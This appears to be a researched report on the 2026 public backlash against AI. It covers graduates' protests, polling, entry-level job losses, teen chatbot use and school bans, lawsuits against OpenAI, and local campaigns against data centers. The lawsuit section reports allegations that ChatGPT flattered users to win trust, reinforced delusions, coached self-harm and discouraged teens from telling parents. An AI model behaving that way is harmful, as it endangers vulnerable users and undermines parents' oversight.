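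Jensen Huang's reception is harder to reconcile with the idea of a generation in revolt. Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on. He spoke about AI and robotics for nearly 20 minutes at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and received a few ovations, according to techyes' *Commencement x AI, Carnegie Mellon edition*. The university quotes him telling graduates that they were all at the same starting line and should "run", not walk. His message was as optimistic as the one Caulfield gave to future journalists and artists, but Carnegie Mellon is known for computer science and robotics, and many of its graduates could expect AI to help their careers.

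Speakers were not always warmly received at technical universities, however. About 200 graduates walked out when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke at Stanford University in June, according to a local report cited by Fortune (2026). The activist group behind the protest said hundreds of students had taken part and that talk of money or "rapidly expanding AI" could no longer win them over.

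These events show that many graduates disliked being told to welcome AI, and the recordings show which words set off the boos, but they can't show how many people agreed. If one in 20 of the 9,000 graduates in a stadium booed, that would be 450 people, which would sound like most of the crowd on a phone recording. The clips that spread were also an unusual selection, because few people search for or share a speech that went quietly. Gizmodo compared the discovery of Borchetta's speech to contact tracing, because people were searching backward for earlier examples of booing.

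### What young people told pollsters

Before any of these speeches, Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV, an education investment firm. The survey ran from February 24 to March 4, 2026. It found that 18% felt hopeful about AI, down from 27% a year earlier. The share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026).

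Hopefulness fell by 9 points. If the 2025 survey was about as large as this one, chance could account for a change of only about 3 points, so the change in mood is very likely real. But fewer than a third of the respondents were angry, and the 82% who did not feel hopeful include people with no strong feelings about AI.

Young people kept using AI even as they soured on it. In the same survey, 51% used it at least weekly, up 4 points from the year before, according to the Walton Family Foundation (2026). Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) calls this a plateau. Kareen Gill, a recent graduate of American University, told NPR that people her age were excited at first by a tool that could write an essay, but did not want it "messing with our job prospects".

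The Pew Research Center series on concern and excitement covers a longer period. The table compares Pew figures for adults under 30 with those for adults aged 65 and over.

| Year | Under 30, more concerned | Under 30, more excited | 65 and over, more concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 25% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 19% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 17% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 19% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 14% | 56% |
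| 2026 | 55% | 11% | 59% |

Young adults' concern kept rising after 2023 while the oldest group's did not, so the gap between them shrank from 19 points to 4 by 2026. Young adults had been the least concerned age group, and much of the apparent youth revolt in May was their concern rising toward the level of the oldest group. The 3-point dip among young adults in 2024 may be noise.

Views about jobs also changed most among young adults. The share of all adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 61% to 73%, compared with increases of 8 points among people aged 30 to 49, 3 points among those aged 50 to 64, and 5 points among those 65 and over. Only 5% of all adults expected AI to lead to more jobs.

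Pessimism was even higher in a March Quinnipiac University poll, in which 81% of Generation Z respondents said AI would decrease job opportunities, Michigan Public reports. The polls are not directly comparable, because a person can expect fewer opportunities for people starting out without expecting fewer jobs overall. Neither question was about respondents' own work, so someone who expects AI to eliminate jobs by 2046 may still feel confident about finding one this summer.

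Zach Hrynowski, a senior education researcher at Gallup, told Axios that worsening prospects for entry-level workers might explain the rise in anger. This is plausible, and the graduates at UCF said much the same about themselves. But Gallup's and Pew's trends don't prove it, because young people also object to AI on other grounds. Maggie Simmons, who was about to graduate from the University of Denver, told NPR that AI was hurting the planet and minority communities as well as threatening jobs. A better test would be to follow the same young people over time and see whether those who failed to find work became angrier than those who found it.

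### Layoffs that executives blamed on AI

Young people had heard about job losses from employers. The Journal reported that a string of high-profile announcements by executives attributing steep job cuts to AI had increased mistrust of it. According to Fox Business, IBM and the payments company Klarna had talked publicly about using AI to reduce their need for some staff, particularly in administrative and entry-level roles.

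Such statements are weak evidence of what AI has done. A company may cut jobs because software now does the work, or to free up money for building or buying AI. In the second case, AI is the reason for the cuts but has not replaced anyone. A Fox Business headline from the same week linked thousands of job cuts at Cisco, which makes networking equipment, to the company's "AI push", which could mean either.

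Skeptics go further and argue that firms use AI to explain cuts they would have made anyway. Crediting AI with a smaller payroll makes an executive sound modern and efficient, and avoids an admission that the company hired too many people during the pandemic. Companies that sell AI have another reason to exaggerate its role, because their own layoffs can help advertise their products.

The timing of the decline in office employment gives the skeptics some support. Employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services peaked in November 2022, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so chatbots can't have started the decline. *Rough time for office workers* (2026), by the Burning Glass Institute, a nonprofit that studies the job market, attributes the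 decline to companies correcting their overhiring, streamlining operations, and automating more work, partly with AI.

AI could still have deepened a decline that began for other reasons. Output per worker has risen in these sectors, because their economic output has kept growing while they employ fewer people. That would happen if AI were taking over some of the work, but also if companies had let go of people they didn't need.

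To tell whether AI replaced the workers a particular company dismissed, an outsider would have to know which tasks they did, whether AI now does them, and whether the company later hired other people for the same work. Companies rarely include any of this in a press release.

### Where beginners are losing out

Companies can shrink without firing anyone by not replacing people who leave, so even a complete list of layoffs would miss most of the change. The applicants who lose out never hear back, and no executive has to announce or explain the decision.

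Hiring data support the graduates' complaint more clearly than layoffs do. Since late 2022, employment among people aged 20 to 24 has fallen modestly in the jobs most exposed to AI, where it could do many of the tasks, while employment among prime-age workers in the same jobs has stayed largely stable. These findings come from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington that doubts predictions of a jobs "bloodbath". It adds that firms seem to be raising their standards and choosing people who can contribute immediately.

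Comparing age groups within the same jobs rules out some explanations other than AI. If customers were buying less software, demand for programmers of every age should fall. But the comparison can't fully isolate AI's effect. When a company freezes hiring because of high interest rates or a surplus of staff, it keeps its experienced workers and turns away beginners, which produces the same gap between young and old. A stronger test would compare companies that face similar conditions but differ in how much AI they use.

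Entry-level positions have also declined as a share of the total. Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025) reports that their share fell from 43% to 28% in software, from 35% to 22% in data work, and from 41% to 26% in consulting. These figures don't show what caused the declines, and software and consulting companies had several reasons to hire fewer beginners after the pandemic.

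Young college graduates depend heavily on office jobs. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* shows that about 63% of employed graduates aged 22 to 27 work in professional, management, business or financial occupations, compared with about 17% of those the same age without a degree. A slowdown in office hiring can therefore hurt a graduating class badly while hardly affecting other people their age.

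AI can hurt graduates who trained for the jobs it threatens, even while the economy as a whole does well. The overall job market was "pretty healthy" in June 2026, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), and the jobs under the greatest threat were a small share of the total.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* on a November 2026 estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found. The two organizations estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did before the pandemic. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing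 workers were "not being hired in the first place".

The researchers made the estimate by extending the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to 2026, which gave about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracting the actual number, about 31.9 million. The difference reflects everything that kept growth below the old trend. The researchers named AI as a possible cause but cautioned that it might not fully explain the gap, since higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might also have contributed.

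The estimate of missing jobs depends heavily on which years define the trend. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, extends the growth of 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment rose 1.9% a year, and finds about twice as many missing jobs as the November report. The November report uses a longer period that includes the deep recession that began in 2007, which lowers the average. Small differences in growth add up. If 30 million jobs grow by 1.9% a year for seven years, they become 34.2 million, but at 1.3% they become 32.8 million, a difference of 1.4 million jobs.

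Levanon argues that growth from 2015 to 2019 was steady enough to reflect a lasting trend and suggests that even a cautious reading leaves 2 million jobs missing. But those were five good years, and their growth may be a poor guide to the next seven. The November figure is safer because its baseline includes bad years as well as good ones. Neither calculation measures AI use, so neither can show how many of the missing jobs AI accounts for.

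The November report also has more direct evidence about AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026. Across the broader economy, it had hardly changed. These percentages are relative to the average, so an average share of 20%, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%. The decline is real but small, and far from the disappearance of entry-level work that some graduates described.

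The comparison with the broader economy helps rule out a general slump in hiring, which would have affected other industries too. But it would be misleading if the industries that use AI most also hired the most beginners during the pandemic, as software probably did. Their entry-level share could then have fallen from an unusual high even if AI had no effect. The report's subtitle, as the Burning Glass Institute gives it, is more confident than this evidence allows, because it refers to "how AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

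The number of missing jobs is also not a count of unemployed people, because some of those who would have filled those jobs took work elsewhere, perhaps for less pay or in jobs that didn't require their degree. The total may therefore look harmless in national statistics while many graduates are worse off than they expected.

Most Americans expect large job losses over 20 years, but the consulting firm McKinsey estimates that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. In its report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) still expect about 11 million workers to need new occupations, with a range from 6 million to 16 million depending on how fast companies adopt automation. More than 70% of the declining employment could be in the lower-paid 40% of jobs, mainly in office support, sales and transportation. If that forecast is right,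 clerks, cashiers and drivers have the most to fear, and few of them were in the audience for the graduation speeches in May.

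## Parents' fears about schooling and children's mental health

The Journal also reported that parents worried AI was undermining education and harming children's mental health. Surveys find both worries, although parents are about evenly split on whether AI will help or harm their own child's education. There is less evidence of actual harm. Trials of AI tutoring reveal little about students who let a chatbot do their homework, and the most serious claims about mental health come from lawsuits.

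### Chatbots and schoolwork

In the fall of 2025, Pew surveyed 1,458 pairs of parents and teenagers aged 13 to 17. The table compares what the teenagers had done and what the parents would accept (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026).

| Use of a chatbot | Teens who have done it | Parents who are OK with it | Parents who are not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 57% | 79% | 6% |
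| Help with schoolwork | 54% | 58% | 23% |
| Fun or entertainment | 47% | 69% | 11% |
| Casual conversation | 16% | 28% | 45% |
| Emotional support or advice | 12% | 18% | 58% |

The 54% includes every teenager who has ever asked a chatbot for help with schoolwork. Only 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 21% did some of it and 23% a little. In households earning less than $30,000 a year, 20% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork this way, compared with 7% in households earning $75,000 or more.

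In Pew's 2024 survey, 26% of teens said they used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). The increase to 54% is partly because the newer survey asked about chatbots in general.

Fifty-nine percent of the teenagers thought students at their school used AI to cheat at least somewhat often. This measures what they believed about their classmates, and few people admit to their own cheating. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, studied teenagers' own habits in *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026). It found that 70% use AI for schoolwork, and that nearly two-thirds of those users do so in ways that hand their thinking over to the software. That would be about 45% of all teenagers, though the figure depends on which uses the group counts as handing over thinking.

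Nearly seven in ten middle and high school students told the research organization RAND that they, too, were concerned about AI eroding their critical thinking (Prothero, 2026, *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills*).

### What parents and teachers think

Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026) reports on a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 720 parents and caregivers of children aged 12 to 18. About as many expected AI to help the quality of their child's education in the long run (34%) as expected it to do harm (36%), and 17% did not yet know. More than a quarter ranked cheating and plagiarism as their greatest concern, ahead of the effect on learning. Only 13.5% thought schools should not teach responsible AI use.

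Teachers were gloomier. In a poll of 545 teachers in April and May 2026, 40% thought AI's effect on education had been negative, 9% positive and 49% mixed, according to Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026). Fifty-four percent believed AI was making it harder for students to learn critical thinking, and 59% believed it was eroding trust between students and teachers. High school teachers, whose students write more essays, were more negative than elementary school teachers (47% compared with 32%). Yet 62% of teachers used AI in their own work, mostly to prepare lessons and materials.

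Parents look far more hostile to AI in *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, which favors a pause. In a YouGov survey of 2,000 parents in July, 75% supported pausing the introduction of AI into schools and 25% opposed it. These figures total 100%, so the survey probably offered no middle answer. *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It's Used Matters*, from a group that promotes school choice, found that only about 19% of parents wanted schools to use little or no AI. The results are compatible because a parent can want schools to wait a year without wanting them to give up AI permanently.

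In September 2026, the country's two largest school districts restricted student use of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. New York City banned it through eighth grade for one year. The ban affects nearly 600,000 children, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. Los Angeles barred students of all ages from using generative AI on school devices. Sequeira (2026) reports in *The largest US school districts restrict student AI use* that about half the candidates for Chicago's school board had signed a pledge for a three-year moratorium.

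Los Angeles had already banned ChatGPT in December 2022, and New York blocked it a month later, but by the following summer both districts were moving toward allowing it, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. The first bans came within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before Pew recorded its large rise in public concern. So officials were alarmed about homework before the backlash, and the difference by 2026 was that more parents were pressing them to act.

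### What trials of AI tutoring can answer

Parents who fear that AI undermines education are worried about what students can do without it. A chatbot can improve a student's homework but leave the student less able to pass an exam alone. Researchers could test for this by randomly giving AI help to some students and not others, then examining both groups without it. Comparing the grades of heavy and light users would be misleading, because students who rely on chatbots may have been struggling already. The two groups also differ in income, according to Pew's survey.

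Most of the available trial results concern whether AI can teach. Two Stanford University groups reviewed the research on AI tutoring and found the strongest results where AI supported human tutors, according to *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*. The results for tutoring by AI alone were much less convincing. In two randomized trials, 40% to 47% of students never used the AI platform, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week.

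That averages about one to three minutes a week for each student with access, or less than two hours over a 36-week school year. Hardly any tool could teach much or do much harm in that time. This is bad news for anyone selling AI tutors, since students mostly ignored the one they were given. But the figures don't show how having a chatbot write every essay affects a teenager.

New York's moratorium may not settle the matter either. The city plans to publish a report on its effects, but the ban covers every grade through eighth, so the city's schools have no similar group of students who kept their access for comparison. Children can also still use chatbots at home. The city's high school trials, which may include up to 50,000 students, would be more informative if officials chose the classes at random.

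### Teenagers who turn to chatbots for support

Emotional support was the only use on Pew's list that most parents rejected. The 12% of teenagers who had tried it would be about 2.5 million people nationally. The share was 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among White teenagers. Among parents earning less than $30,000, 30% accepted it, compared with 18% of those earning $75,000 or more. The cost of counseling might explain some of this, but Pew did not ask about it.

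Many parents would not know if their child was using chatbots. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 64% of teenagers used chatbots, but only 51% of parents thought their child did, and 42% of parents had never discussed chatbots with their child.

Other surveys give higher figures for personal use because they define it more broadly. CHC, a children's mental health organization, cites Common Sense Media figures showing that about one in three teenagers has used an AI companion for social interaction or relationships, which includes role-playing and practicing conversation as well as emotional support. In a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, 20% of AI users and 42% of daily users said they would find it hard to stay away from AI (Gallagher, 2026, *How Kids and Teen Actually Use AI*).

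None of these surveys measures harm. Teenagers may confide in chatbots because they are already lonely, so finding more distress among users would not show that chatbots caused it. A teenager who finds comfort in a chatbot may also be better off than one with nobody to talk to. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to track the same teenagers' mental health over time, starting before they first used chatbots.

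Product tests show only how a chatbot responds to a child in trouble. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that includes alerts to parents. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, and its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk". After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have. But it refused explicit sexual role-play and generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm.

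The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so the institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history. OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Both explanations fit the results, because an account several weeks old would have had time to finish linking and build up a history. Testing new accounts a day after linking would show which explanation is right.

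OpenAI also disputed the finding on crisis referrals, saying its own data showed more hotline information reaching users under 18 during the period. This only partly answers the criticism, because an increase in referrals does not show how many ChatGPT failed to make.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The first suits came from families. One, over the death of a boy named Adam, alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide and wrote a note for him, according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for minors into its products, including age prediction and parental tools. "We know pointing to this work will not bring a child back," the company added.

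On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. It also alleges that ChatGPT causes addiction and cognitive harm and collects data from minors without meaningful parental oversight. The suit names Sam Altman as a defendant and seeks to hold him personally liable, according to Gold's *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children*.

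Less than two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of state attorneys general, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The states acted without waiting for Congress, where Senator Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors.

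The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

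OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and that no system can be perfect. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the company said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. But the lawsuits are about unusual users, and an average of 15 minutes could include a few teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for hours. OpenAI's August changes may matter more in court because, as Fortune points out, the incidents in the suits could all predate them.

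The states may have an easier case to prove than the families. A family suing over a death generally has to show that the chatbot contributed to it. The eight states are suing under consumer protection laws, where much depends on whether a company misled the public about its product. A state could therefore win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, and a win would not show how often chatbots harm children. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so some users would be in crisis even if it had no effect on anyone's mental health.

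### Anger left over from social media

As one explanation for these fears, the Journal report cited Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who partly blamed AI's poor standing on "lingering anger at social-media companies". That wording comes from the full text in To Vima, and Newser's version of the remark was closer to it than Raw Story's.

Social media companies had just lost two major cases. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user with an addictive product, and the companies had to pay $6 million. According to the Miami Herald text, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from sexual predators. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement of child-safety claims by nearly every state.

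Some opponents of AI link their concerns to social media. Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader who chairs the conservative group Humans First, traced her activism to weak regulation and to what she called the "monster of social media", according to the Miami Herald text. When New York announced its school moratorium, state senator Jabari Brisport, a former teacher, said officials "took too long to respond" to social media and smartphones. The law firm representing Kentucky in a suit over AI chatbots also had a leading role in the social media addiction cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

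The polls support Lehane's explanation only weakly. The best evidence for it is Milltown Partners' finding that attitudes to AI and large technology companies predicted opposition to data centers better than living near one did. But that finding combines views of AI with views of the companies and doesn't isolate views of social media. A direct test would be to ask the same people about Meta and about AI, then check whether those angriest at Meta had turned most against AI.

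The timing also suggests that anger at social media was not the main cause. Pew found that approval of technology companies had dropped sharply by 2019, yet concern about AI barely changed between 2021 and late 2022, then rose sharply after ChatGPT's release. The March verdicts had no visible effect either. Annenberg finished its first round of interviews on March 20, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, and the same people were no more pessimistic about AI that summer. Anger at social media may have made parents quicker to suspect chatbots, but it can't explain why concern rose when it did.

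## How residents block a data center

Residents who oppose a data center can often start at city hall, because a developer usually needs several local approvals before construction begins. They have fought projects at nearly every approval step and have won often enough to worry developers. Even so, data center construction in the main North American markets reached a record in the first half of 2026.

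### The approvals a developer needs

A developer first looks for a large site near power lines. It often buys an option on the land, which gives it the right to buy the site later at an agreed price. The public usually knows nothing at this stage. Companies commonly ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements that bar them from naming the company or describing its plans. Secrecy keeps landowners from raising their prices and competitors from learning where a company will build, but it leaves residents less time to organize.

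Residents can object to secrecy about a data center as well as to the data center itself. In San Angelo, Texas, opponents tried to recall Mayor Tom Thompson over negotiations to sell city land for a 1.2-gigawatt data center. The petition fell short, and Thompson denied any wrongdoing. But San Angelo Live's *Recall of San Angelo's Mayor Fails* (2026) reports that some observers believe the threat of a recall pushed city leaders to tell the public more.

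Official documents can also be vague about what a developer will build. In Pine Island, Minnesota, the city reviewed the environmental effects of up to 3 million square feet of "general light industrial" or "technology center" space. Soon after the city approved the review, the developer applied for permits for a data center, and later named Google as the company behind the project. The data center could need up to 2,700 megawatts, nearly twice as much as the one in Saline Township, Michigan. A nonprofit challenged the review in court. Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy's *Legal updates on MCEA's data center cases* reports that on May 22, 2026, a few weeks before construction was expected to start, a judge ordered the developer to stop all of it.

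Many sites also need rezoning. Zoning rules limit what an owner can build on each piece of land, and the rules for farmland rarely allow a data center. If the site is outside city limits, the city may first annex it, or bring it within its boundaries. Rezoning normally requires public notice, a hearing and a vote by the city council or county board, so it often gives residents their first formal say. Stopping a project at this stage also costs the least, because the developer has not yet started to build.

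The developer then needs electricity, water and environmental permits. State agencies make many of these decisions, as they did with the Michigan power contracts, so residents who have persuaded the city council may have to start again with state officials.

### Lawsuits, moratoriums and recalls

Opponents who sue to stop a data center usually argue that officials broke a rule about public notice, open meetings or environmental review. Judges seldom decide whether the project itself is a good idea. A successful lawsuit can cancel an approval, but the council may be able to correct the mistake and approve the project again.

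Many suits never get that far. A judge in Sangamon County, Illinois, dismissed the county's first data center lawsuit on November 6, four months after opponents filed it. The ruling affirmed the county board's authority over zoning, public health and building safety (Raju, 2026, *Judge dismisses county's first data center lawsuit*).

A lawsuit can still help opponents by delaying a project, since the developer may be paying for land and engineers while it waits. Quality Technology Services had spent years planning a 2,100-acre data center near Manassas National Battlefield Park in Virginia. It dropped the project in July after local protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global (2026).

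Moratoriums also give residents time and spare them from fighting each project separately. They can be challenged in court because a local government can pause only what state law allows it to regulate. The Minnesota suburb of Eagan adopted a one-year moratorium in February 2026. MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026) reports that a data center owner sued in June, arguing that the city lacked the power to impose it and asking for $50,000 in damages. Hill County, Texas, repealed its moratorium after developer interests challenged it in federal court and adopted new approval procedures instead, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). Large cities, including Seattle, have also adopted moratoriums.

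A moratorium on new projects may come too late to stop one that is already approved. E&E News' *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal* reports that voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, overwhelmingly passed a referendum in April to restrict future projects. Oracle and OpenAI were already building a $15 billion data center campus there.

When officials vote for a data center, residents can try to remove them through a recall, a special election on whether to dismiss an official before the end of a term. Organizers must collect a minimum number of signatures to force one. In San Angelo, the minimum is 30% of the votes cast in the last election for that seat, so a few dozen people can force a recall where turnout was very low. Opponents needed 2,971 signatures to force a vote on the mayor, but only 47 for Councilmember Harry Thomas, whose last election drew 155 votes.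 They submitted 62 for Thomas, and the council scheduled his recall for November 3, according to San Angelo Live's *Anti-Data Center Group Fails to Recall Councilman Joe Self* (2026).

Opponents also forced recall elections elsewhere. In Yukon, Oklahoma, a city of more than 25,000 people, they collected 1,451 valid signatures to recall Mayor Brian Pillmore, according to KGOU's *Yukon mayor faces recall after data center backlash* (2026). In Independence, Missouri, they gathered enough signatures to force a recall vote on Councilman John Perkins, who had supported a hyperscale data center, KSHB reports. But recalling an official doesn't revoke the approvals that the official voted for.

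### Festus, Missouri

The Journal cited Festus as an example of anger that had changed an election. Residents there tried most of the methods available, but the project had not been stopped when the Journal published its report.

Festus is a city of 12,000 people about half an hour south of St. Louis. In November 2025, CRG, the development arm of the construction company Clayco, announced plans to spend between $1 billion and $6 billion on a data center there, according to Government Technology. CRG would prepare the 361-acre site for another company to operate. CRG had not identified that company by June 2026.

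Erica Carter, who lives a few minutes' drive away, had never heard of a data center before going to a town meeting in November. A neighbor explained what one was and asked for volunteers to run petitions, attend meetings and speak to reporters. KCUR's *Missouri residents opposed a data center. Their effort became national news* (2026) reports that Carter's first thought was "Oh, gross. This is not for me." A presentation by Clayco's chief executive, Bob Clark, changed Carter's mind because Clark did not seem to be telling the truth.

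Carter then organized a petition that would require a public vote before the city approved any data center in the next decade. Volunteers went door to door and collected more than 1,400 signatures, roughly 12% of the population. On February 6, another resident sued to overturn the city's new data center rules and its annexation of land for the project, according to Leader Publications' *Festus faces second lawsuit over data centers*.

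On March 30, hundreds of people packed a high school gym to demand that the council reject the data center. The council approved it 6–2. Eight days later, all four incumbents running for reelection lost. Carter said turnout was more than double the usual.

Mayor Sam Richards told the radio station KMOX that a "vocal minority" had worked hard and made a difference, but that he still wasn't convinced most residents opposed the data center. His theory of a content, silent majority is hard to believe, because all four incumbents lost in a high-turnout election. The election wasn't a referendum on the data center alone, though, and some voters may have been angrier about secrecy than about the building.

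The new members could not simply reverse the approval because the city had signed a contract with CRG before the election. Two days after the vote, a residents' group called Wake Up JeffCo and four property owners sued the city and CRG to undo both the contract and the rezoning, KBIA (2026) reports. One of the plaintiffs, Mary Fakes, lives about 300 yards from the site. The plaintiffs allege that the council broke the open meetings law. Their suit includes text messages that officials exchanged months before the public knew the details. In one, an official called the opponents "a sideshow of uneducated people".

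### The failed recalls in Festus

The election had replaced only half of the eight-member council because the other four seats were not on the ballot. One of those four members resigned on April 13. In May, opponents filed petitions to recall the other three, David Boyer, Kevin Dennis and Michael Cook, along with Mayor Richards. Each petition needed signatures from 25% of the registered voters in the member's ward, or in the whole city for the mayor, according to KCUR's *Data center opponents in a Missouri town file to recall mayor* (2026).

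The county clerk certified all four petitions, but on June 8 the council refused to put them on the ballot. Leader Publications' *Festus City Council derails recalls* reports the votes. Three were 4–3, and Boyer and Dennis each voted against holding their own recall election. Cook abstained on his, and Richards, who was also facing recall, broke the 3–3 tie in Cook's favor.

The three targeted members could not have won those votes alone. Allen McCarthy, who had just been elected to replace a supporter of the data center, voted with them every time. The crowd shouted insults at McCarthy, who declined to explain the votes afterward.

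The city's lawyer, Brian Malone, had advised that the petitions were insufficient. He said Missouri courts define misconduct in office as an unlawful act or a failure to perform a legal duty, and the petitions complained only of poor transparency. Steve Jeffrey, a lawyer for the opponents, replied that the council has no right to review petitions once the clerk has certified them. On June 18, a resident asked a court to order the elections, Leader Publications reports. Malone may be right about misconduct, but if Jeffrey is right about the procedure, the council had no authority to rule on petitions against its own members.

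### What happened to the Festus project

The project advanced slowly while the two sides argued. Carbery reported in *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project* that CRG still had not submitted plans or applied for permits in mid-June. On June 29, CRG (2026) presented a design smaller than the maximum the city's rules allowed. It placed the buildings farther from the edge of the property, behind landscaped banks of earth, and used closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water instead of constantly evaporating more. These changes address common complaints about data centers, so the opponents may have won concessions even without stopping the project.

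CRG's president, Chris McKee, said in July that he hoped to start construction in November (Carbery, *CRG hopes to begin data center work in November*). By September 28, half of the city council's seats had changed hands over the project. That day, the council authorized an agreement with an engineering firm to begin work on water system improvements for the data center (Carbery, *City Council OKs engineering work tied to data center development*).

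The Wake Up JeffCo lawsuit remained open after a judge refused on July 17 to grant a default judgment, which would have decided the case without a hearing on its merits (Carbery, *Judge tells both sides in data center lawsuit to communicate better*). The next major step is a summary judgment hearing on December 10 (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*). A judge can use summary judgment to decide a case without a trial when the two sides do not dispute the important facts.

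Festus held its election after the council's vote and the contract, so voters punished the officials, but opponents still needed a court to stop the project. If the election had come first, the four new members and the two who voted no might have been able to stop it.

### The gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi

Opponents can also challenge the equipment that a data center depends on. Elon Musk's company xAI runs its chatbot, Grok, from a data center called Colossus 2 in South Memphis, Tennessee. Some of the power comes from gas turbines in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, so Memphis voters have no say over the officials who regulate the turbines.

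xAI brought 27 turbines to Southaven in the summer of 2025. Mississippi officials told the company in a letter that it could run them without an air permit because they were "temporary" and "mobile", according to Rozier in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven*. The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds or operates a major source of air pollution. Environmental lawyers said the law has no exception for mobile turbines, and the US Environmental Protection Agency later ruled that turbines like these need permits.

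The NAACP, a civil rights organization, took up the case. The Clean Air Act lets private groups sue polluters after giving 60 days' notice. The NAACP gave notice on February 13, 2026. It sued on April 14, seeking penalties of up to $124,400 a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026).

Two environmental law groups, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, represent the NAACP. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* says the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. It could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog, and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. These figures are what the turbines can emit, and actual emissions may be lower.

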